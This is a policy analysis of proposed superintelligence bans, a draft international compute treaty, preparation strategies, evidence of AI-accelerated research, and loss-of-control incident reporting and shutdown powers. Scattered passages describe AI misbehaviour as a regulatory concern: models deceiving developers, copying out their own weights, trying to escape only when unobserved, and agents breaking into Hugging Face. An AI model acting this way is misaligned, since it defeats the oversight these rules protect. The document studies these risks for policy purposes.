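Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

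Two other American bills take less direct routes. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require testing but would not ban anything outright. The Department of Energy would test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. The department would also help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence and propose options for oversight. Congress has not enacted the bill.

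Sanders's earlier AI Data Center Moratorium Act would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It went to the Senate commerce committee in March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Such a moratorium is easy to check because nobody can hide a large building site for long, but developers could still train more capable models in the data centres they already have.

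### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to ban superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems and establish "monitoring and control powers". MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that the bill would restrict the precursors of superintelligence and have Britain lead negotiations on an international agreement.

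ControlAI has used more than one definition of superintelligence. Its campaign strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, describes systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A separate amendment that Sobel supports, published in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defines superintelligence as AI that could compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system might meet the second definition long before the first, because it would not need to be more intelligent than all of humanity to destabilise a country.

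On enforcing a ban, Sobel argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) for a regulatory regime to monitor AI development, with the AI Security Institute as a possible regulator. This would be a big change for the institute, which now studies AI systems and has no legal power to stop them.

The bill is unlikely to pass. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government briefly argue for a new law, and very few such bills succeed without ministers' support. In *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November.

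The government prefers to let existing regulators deal with most AI systems where people use them, such as a medical regulator handling a diagnostic tool, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This works well for products but leaves a gap for a system that does its damage inside the developer's data centre, before it has any users. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A politician can accept much of the argument for restraint without supporting a ban. Burnham, for example, warned on 30 November that AI could develop faster than people can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026).

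### The calls at the United Nations

World leaders also discussed control of AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

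None of these calls amounts to a ban. A country can support human control and responsible pacing without agreeing to stop anything, which probably helped persuade 22 countries to sign. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls but wanted enforceable measures. These include licences before developers build or release a system, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Countries could also bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. This would give some influence to governments that have no leading AI developer of their own, because the companies want access to their customers.

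### How MIRI's international agreement would work

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of an executive council that governs it. Other countries would join over time, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure or pushed by economic sanctions. The agreement would then work as follows:

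1. **Limit the computing used in training.** The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.
2. **Find and register the chips.** Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
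3. **Verify how people use them.** Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at first, to check whether operators were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might later replace some inspections.
4. **Restrict research.** The coalition would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or that helps people evade verification. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.
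5. **Respond to violations.** Export controls would keep chips away from countries outside the agreement. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

The 10²⁴ limit is strict by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using that model under the agreement, but nobody could train another at the same scale. The halt might last for decades. It could end once researchers had a record of solving control problems over several years and the coalition had set up a monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

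The fifth step is the vaguest. Scher and colleagues compare it to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements, some of which involved military force. A threat of force might deter a secret project, but it could also start a war over a data centre whose purpose the attackers had misjudged.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

An example shows why the plan limits both chips and research. Suppose a group uses 16 H100s for a forbidden training run. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the group achieves 40% of that maximum.

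- Speed of the cluster: 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second
- Time to reach the limit: 10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

Five years gives inspectors, informants and electricity companies plenty of time to notice a training run, but the run could be shorter. An H100 works about twice as fast with less precise numbers, which can be good enough for training, and this would cut the time to two and a half years. Ten such clusters linked over the internet might finish in six months if slow connections did not hold them back. The same warehouse would pass 10²² operations, the level at which a run needs approval, in 18 days, so the chip limit does little to enforce this lower threshold.

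Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a group that waited before starting could build an equally capable model much faster:

| Years of progress before the run starts | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
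|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1 week |

By the fifth year the run would need no approval, because it would fall below 10²² operations. The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

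Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A comparable invention would reduce the five years in the warehouse to about eight months, and inspectors might get no warning.

This is why the agreement restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. Policing them would still be harder than counting chips, because researchers can test an idea on a small computer and pass it on in a conversation, and AI systems can increasingly do some of the research.

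### Rivals might not stop

A common objection is that a country that stops will hand the lead to a less careful rival. Scher and colleagues partly agree, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

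Supporters of a ban or halt reply that every country would lose if anyone built an uncontrollable system, so each has a reason to stop if it can check that the others have stopped too. Some developers say they would accept such a deal. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, and reports a similar statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Such statements are easy to make while nobody else is stopping, but they suggest that the problem is partly a lack of coordination, rather than a determination to build superintelligence whatever the risk.

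In the interview with Cappelletti, Sanders pointed to the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as evidence that rivals can make such agreements. The treaty shows that deep distrust does not rule out inspections. However, it covered missiles, which inspectors could count. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, and a country that hides some of them, or finds a way to need fewer, gains an advantage its rivals cannot see. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might someday suspect a secret project and have to decide whether to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

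The objection is therefore strong against a ban in one country and weaker against a verified agreement. It also applies to the British and American bills, which is why both include a push for international rules. Without such rules, a national ban would mostly just delay superintelligence, and a British ban would delay it less than an American one because most of the leading developers are outside Britain.

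### Nobody can define the target precisely

A ban also needs a definition that courts can apply. The first version of the Sanders–Casar definition covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. A prosecutor could plausibly have argued that existing models already qualified, since they outperform most people in many subjects. The version introduced in Congress covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains, but it leaves open whether "human" means an average person or the best expert. The ambiguity matters because the penalty is 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down criminal laws too vague for people to know what they forbid.

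The other half of the definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This describes the danger more directly, but that ability is hard to test for safely, because a convincing demonstration would be the disaster the law was meant to prevent.

Supporters reply that legislators can ban things that are easier to recognise. ControlAI's campaign plan would prohibit precursors of superintelligence, including automated AI research and hacking, and require companies to show, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Examiners can test for hacking ability, but banning it would affect existing systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had this ability, and companies use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

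A limit on computing is clearer still. It works like a speed limit, which is an imperfect measure of dangerous driving but lets drivers know whether they are breaking the law. Its weakness is that the same amount of computing produces more capable systems over time. The thresholds in the proposals differ by a factor of 100, from 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's agreement to 10²⁶ in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. At the historical rate, that gap equals about four years of progress. Any legislature that used such a limit would have to give someone the power to change it quickly.

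Combining definitions based on capability and computing power may work best. The Sanders–Casar bill already uses capability to define what it bans and computing power to define what it pauses. With this combination, a developer could know in advance when to ask permission, even if nobody could say exactly where superintelligence begins.

### The benefits people would give up

Superintelligence might cure diseases and make people much richer, so halting it could mean more deaths and less wealth. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo some benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they say people could keep using today's AI and developers could still build specialised systems. Aguirre also argues that controllable tools could drive scientific discovery and cure diseases. Nobody knows how much of the benefit such tools could deliver. If they could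 deliver most of it, people would lose fairly little from a halt.

The case for delay also depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, building it now has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and waiting would remove this risk entirely. The expected loss from going ahead is then 800 million lives, as many as would be lost in a delay of about 27 years. With a 1% risk, the break-even delay is less than three years.

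The calculation would favour a longer halt if it included future generations, because extinction would prevent them from existing. It would favour a shorter one if it assumed that a halt reduces the risk without eliminating it. The calculation is too crude to set a policy, but it shows why two people who both want to save lives can disagree about a halt of several decades. It also gives supporters of restraint a reason to specify how a ban would end.

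### Who would hold the power to enforce a ban

Finally, a ban strong enough to work would give its enforcers a great deal of power. Under MIRI's agreement, governments would track chips, monitor training and question scientists about their research. The council would start with only two members, one of them an authoritarian state, so other countries would have to follow rules they had little part in making. The American bill has a smaller version of this problem, because the department that grants charters could favour large companies or those friendly to the president.

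Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict some nuclear research. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control between countries and transparency as safeguards against abuse.

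This reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts it is coming will see governments gaining powers immediately to protect against something that may never happen. A legislature could narrow this disagreement by confining the enforcement body's inspectors to large data centres, letting companies and researchers challenge its decisions in court, and making its powers expire unless legislators vote to renew them. But each safeguard has a drawback. A developer could use court challenges to delay an urgent shutdown, and inspectors confined to large data centres would never find the 16 chips in the warehouse.

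## The case for preparing in case restraint fails

A ban on superintelligence might never pass, and a country or company might break one that did. Supporters of preparation want laws and institutions that would limit the harm in either case.

### Decisions that cannot wait for better AI

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought base their case for preparation on the speed of change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that the amount of research work AI systems could do is growing about 25-fold a year, because models run about 10 times more efficiently each year on about 2.5 times as much hardware. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI systems matched human researchers and these trends continued, a century of technological progress might take less than a decade.

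People and institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Elections, court hearings and budgets would still keep to their usual timetables.

Some problems cannot be left to superintelligence because they will arrive before it does. A politician or company head could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and any superintelligence built later would then belong to them. One objection to preparing for problems other than control is that the preparations will not matter if people cannot control superintelligence, and that if they can, it will solve those problems better than anyone could today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, paying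 more chemists to look for drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster.

Some solutions also take years, even with excellent advice, because people have to negotiate treaties and train staff. Others are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, so both have a reason to agree now to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to sign. It might also have little reason to keep an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very hard.

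Much of this argument assumes that superintelligence will do what somebody tells it to. For an official worried about incomplete control, the most useful point is the one about delays, because a new inspectorate takes years to build whether or not AI follows instructions.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) looks for policies that people with different values could support. Its "vector field" approach, as Rost describes it, maps the direction in which features of the situation push policy, whatever values someone starts with. For example, a socialist and a libertarian want different tax systems, but both have a reason to want a government that can decide faster when events speed up. The paper's list of desirable features includes adaptability, less turbulence, benefits for everyone who bears the risk, and the ability to stabilise the world if that is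 necessary to avoid a catastrophe. This last item overlaps with restraint, since governments would need the means to enforce a halt before they all agreed they wanted one. Rost objects that the paper does not specify necessary conditions, so an official could use it to compare two policies but not to tell whether either is good enough.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, gives three reasons why limiting what AI systems can do will not be enough. Smaller and smaller groups can train advanced systems, the limits sometimes fail, and they also block good uses. Society therefore also has to adapt to capabilities that have already spread.

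Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. If anyone could download an AI agent able to break into hospital networks, avoidance would mean discouraging people from using it that way, perhaps with criminal penalties or identity checks on customers who rent servers. Defence would mean making the attack fail or do less damage, for example by repairing flaws in the hospital's software and keeping patient records on a separate network. Remedy would mean limiting the harm after an attack, for example by having nurses work from paper charts while technicians restore the backups.

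The paper applies this scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control. Avoidance is least suited to loss of control, because a prison sentence might deter an AI agent's developer but not the agent. Defence and remedy are more dependable because they can work even when no one knows who or what is attacking. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July 2026 break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible.

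Supporters of preparation disagree about how much it would cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the preparation costs little if the intelligence explosion never happens, and compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire. Bernardi and colleagues expect sufficient adaptation to require considerable investment. Both could be right about different measures, since replacing the old software in every hospital would cost far more than teaching a few hundred civil servants about AI.

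### Resilience without superintelligence

People can favour preparation without expecting superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and expect the full economic effects to take decades because organisations change slowly. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept for predicting what AI will do, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than try to stop AI from spreading. In their view, keeping AI in a few hands makes society more fragile because everyone then depends on the same few systems.

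Although they reject most of the case for a ban, their argument partly supports preparation. However, slow adoption protects better against bad products than against attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage before any customer had adopted them.

### How much time institutions have

How urgent it is to prepare depends on how fast AI is improving, and some of the best evidence comes from inside the leading companies. METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

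METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

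In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.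 A government that watches only products on the market may therefore learn about an acceleration late.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, drew out what it would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If both normally contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
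2. Researchers need computing to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. In a simple model where the two matter equally, results grow with the square root of labour. Getting results two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten.

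Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which is close. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. But the calculation depends on a very simple model and on a doubling that METR itself considers highly uncertain. Faster progress on tasks with clear answers might also not carry over to messier work.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on that model. The report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of the work. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the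 lab, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both findings can be true. Anthropic may be further along, and writing code faster does not speed up a whole project if people spend most of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results. DeepMind was assessing itself, and METR, though independent, could not publish its best evidence. Planning as if either result described the whole industry would be unwise.

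For a legislator, the difference matters most for slow projects. Suppose an inspectorate takes four years to set up. If AI keeps improving at the old pace, the systems it inspects will be four years more advanced than those it was designed for. If AI improves twice as fast, they will be ahead by what would have been eight years of progress at the old pace. A government can buy backup servers in a few months, so it doesn't have to predict as precisely when it will need them.

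Officials might want to tie preparations to a warning sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on one in advance, such as the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. But people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even when they have the same private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

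### Whether preparation would undermine restraint

Supporters of a ban have reason to worry that preparation makes superintelligence seem inevitable. If ministers publish plans for living with AI that nobody controls, developers can cite the plans as evidence that the state expects such AI and can cope with it. Flood walls can have a similar effect, because people feel safe enough to build houses behind them. But Cold War governments built fallout shelters and still negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. Perhaps the limits would have been stricter without the shelters, but it is hard to know, and any estimate of the effect on AI policy would also be a guess.

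Preparation and prevention probably compete most for legislators' time and for the few officials who understand AI well. They compete much less for other resources. For example, the engineers who secure hospital networks are not the people who would negotiate a treaty on AI chips.

A more fundamental objection is that no institution could withstand a superintelligence. Rost gives this some support by testing whether a superintelligence could hold a limited governing role under six requirements, including accountability and people's ability to correct it. Rost finds structural failures in four. Better institutional design might fix two of these, but Rost thinks the other two need new political theory. Citizens could not understand the superintelligence's reasons for its decisions, and they could not effectively contest the power of something permanently more capable than they are. The safeguards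 would also tend to fail together, because they all depend on people's capacity for oversight. A superintelligence that had taken power without permission would presumably be even harder to restrain.

The objection is probably right about a hostile superintelligence that is already established. It is much weaker for the earlier period, when AI systems are less capable, and for the less severe losses of control that Stix and colleagues call "deviation" and "bounded". How much the objection matters depends on how much of the expected harm comes from the worst case. If 90% of that harm comes from a permanent loss of control that no institution could prevent or soften, even perfect preparation for everything else would remove only the other 10%.

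### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these objections interact. Let *r* be the chance that restraint holds if nobody prepares, *d* the share of the harm that preparation would remove if restraint failed, and *h* how much preparing lowers the chance that restraint holds. Let the harm from an unprepared failure equal 1.

- Expected harm without preparation: 1 − *r*
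- Expected harm with preparation: (1 − *r* + *h*)(1 − *d*)

Ignoring cost, preparation helps if the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

(1 − *r*)*d* > *h*(1 − *d*)

The left side is the harm that preparation prevents when restraint would have failed anyway, and the right side is the harm that remains when restraint fails because of the preparation.

Suppose *r* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.2. The left side is then 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the right side is 0.8*h*, so preparation helps if *h* is less than 0.1. Preparation would do more harm than good only if it cut the chance of successful restraint from 60% to below 50%. If it cut the chance to 55%, expected harm would still fall from 0.40 to 0.36.

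The table gives the break-even value of *h*, in percentage points, for other assumptions:

| Chance that restraint holds without preparation | Preparation removes 5% of harm | Preparation removes 20% | Preparation removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7 | 17.5 | Helps whatever the fall |
| 60% | 2.1 | 10 | 40 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

Someone who expects most failures to end in extinction belongs in the 5% column, where even a small loss of support for a ban could outweigh the benefits of preparation. This is a coherent reason to oppose preparation, and better evidence about the pace of AI might not change that person's mind. The loss of support should matter much less to someone who thinks a ban is unlikely to pass.

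The model omits several things besides cost. It treats restraint as either holding or failing, but a ban that lasted ten years and then collapsed would leave more time to prepare. It also omits harm from AI systems that a ban would not cover, such as existing hacking agents. Including this harm would strengthen the case for preparation, though governments could also abuse powers they acquired to prepare, which would weaken it. The model's biggest simplification is to give all preparation the same *h*, when some measures would make restraint more likely to hold. For those measures *h* is negative, so preparing reduces expected harm even if *d* is small.

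### Sorting the measures

The measures that aid restraint mostly help governments see and stop what developers are doing. Examples include a register of large data centres, officials who can test AI systems themselves, and a legal right to inspect unreleased models. Governments would need all of these both to enforce a ban and to carry out an emergency plan for an out-of-control system. A deal between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence could also help, because each would have less to fear from losing the race.

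Other measures are roughly neutral because they are useful against ordinary dangers too. Hospitals need backups and paper procedures in case of criminal hacking or a power cut. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect new pathogens, which would help in a natural pandemic. Supporting these measures doesn't require believing that superintelligence is coming, so Narayanan and Kapoor's readers could support them as readily as MIRI's. An official who cannot decide how likely restraint is to succeed could reasonably start with these measures.

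A few preparations may weaken restraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse want public servants to be able to use the most advanced AI so that governments can keep up with events, but a ministry that depends on a developer's models will find it harder to shut that developer down. Paying citizens a share of the profits from superintelligence would give voters a reason to want it built. To reduce these problems, the ministry could keep enough staff to do essential work without AI, and legislators could withhold the payments until developers had shown that they could control the technology.

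MacAskill and Moorhouse's most contentious suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers found better algorithms now, there would be fewer left to find later, and the fastest period of change might be more manageable. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit this kind of research. The suggestion makes some sense if an intelligence explosion is certain to happen, but it would be a serious mistake if restraint could have worked, because the discoveries could not be undone.

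## Reporting and stopping an AI system that is out of control

A government needs a way to deal with an AI system that is already out of control, whether or not it bans the most dangerous AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem, so officials may not have time to settle who does what during the emergency.

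### An emergency plan in seven steps

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggest borrowing from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. A plan for AI could run as follows:

1. Detect the problem. Developers watch their own systems, but a hosting company or a victim may notice first. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree beforehand on what counts as a loss of control and how to recognise one.
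2. Report it. Developers need one office to call at any hour, and their employees need a protected way to call it if managers will not.
3. Decide who is in charge. The law should name one official and a deputy, or the police, the cyber agency and the commerce ministry may each wait for the others. RAND runs exercises in which participants act as the senior members of the US National Security Council during an AI crisis.
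4. Restrict the system or shut it down. Responders might slow it, disable one capability, suspend some accounts or stop it completely. The mildest measure that works is usually best, because a hospital may depend on the same model.
5. Warn others, including customers, hosting companies and foreign governments.
6. Restore services, using a backup or an earlier version of the model.
7. Investigate. Someone has to preserve the records and the model's weights (the numbers that training sets inside it) before anyone deletes them.

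The fourth and seventh steps can conflict, since deleting every copy of a model removes the danger but also destroys the best evidence. Investigators could keep one copy on a machine with no network connection.

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese national standards committee published an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

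### What developers have to report

Governments agree more on whether developers should report incidents than on which incidents they should report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries and American states still disagree on key definitions. The table compares the rules in California and New York with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
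|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Loss of control, or theft or alteration of weights, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Largely the same as California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights |
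| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or another public safety agency in the 24-hour cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
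| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None under the code; under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force? | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | The code is voluntary; the Act's reporting duty has applied since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 |

California sets a high threshold for reporting. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a model escaped and took control of a thousand servers without injuring anyone, its developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Under the European code, the developer would have to report within five days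 that a model had copied out its own weights, even if no one was hurt. Companies that have not signed the code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the AI Act.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments aligned it with California's. The amendments left New York's shorter deadline in place. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) adds that the new office can also write its own rules.

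A report helps only if the recipient acts on it. A Californian report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and that even the versions legislators see may omit trade secrets. The state will publish summaries from 2027. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of an escape could help someone repeat it, but other developers need to know about flaws their own systems might have.

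Mandatory reporting could also backfire. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about a federal bill, points out that a developer can reduce its reports by training a model not to escape or by inadvertently teaching it to try only when nobody is watching. Both would look like progress, so a regulator should not treat a falling number of reports as proof of better control. It could also send in its own testers when a developer reports nothing for a long time.

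### Whether Congress will override the states

The American rules may not last. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would indefinitely bar states from setting their own requirements for developers to report incidents or disclose catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill as targets. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

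Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026, so California's law still applied and New York's was due to take effect on schedule. The FRONTIER Act, like the Sanders–Casar bill, will lapse in January 2027 if it has not passed.

Federal rules would not necessarily be weaker. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make developers report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set up a way to receive reports, while its ban on state rules has no delayed start. Read literally, this could leave developers with nowhere they had to report for up to six months. Congress could fix this by keeping the state rules until the department can receive reports. New York's law takes a gentler approach, letting the state accept federal rules as an alternative standard for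 incident reports, according to Davis Polk.

### Who can order a shutdown in the United States

No federal statute expressly lets an official order a developer to shut down a dangerous AI model. The president has emergency powers over matters such as foreign transactions, but Congress did not write them for this purpose, and a developer could challenge their use in court. Police who suspect a crime can seize computers with a warrant. Courts can also authorize changes to private machines. In 2021, one let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned American servers.

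California did not require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models. A State Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft of SB 53 noted that developers would have to disclose whether they had this ability, but would not have to maintain it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them to, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

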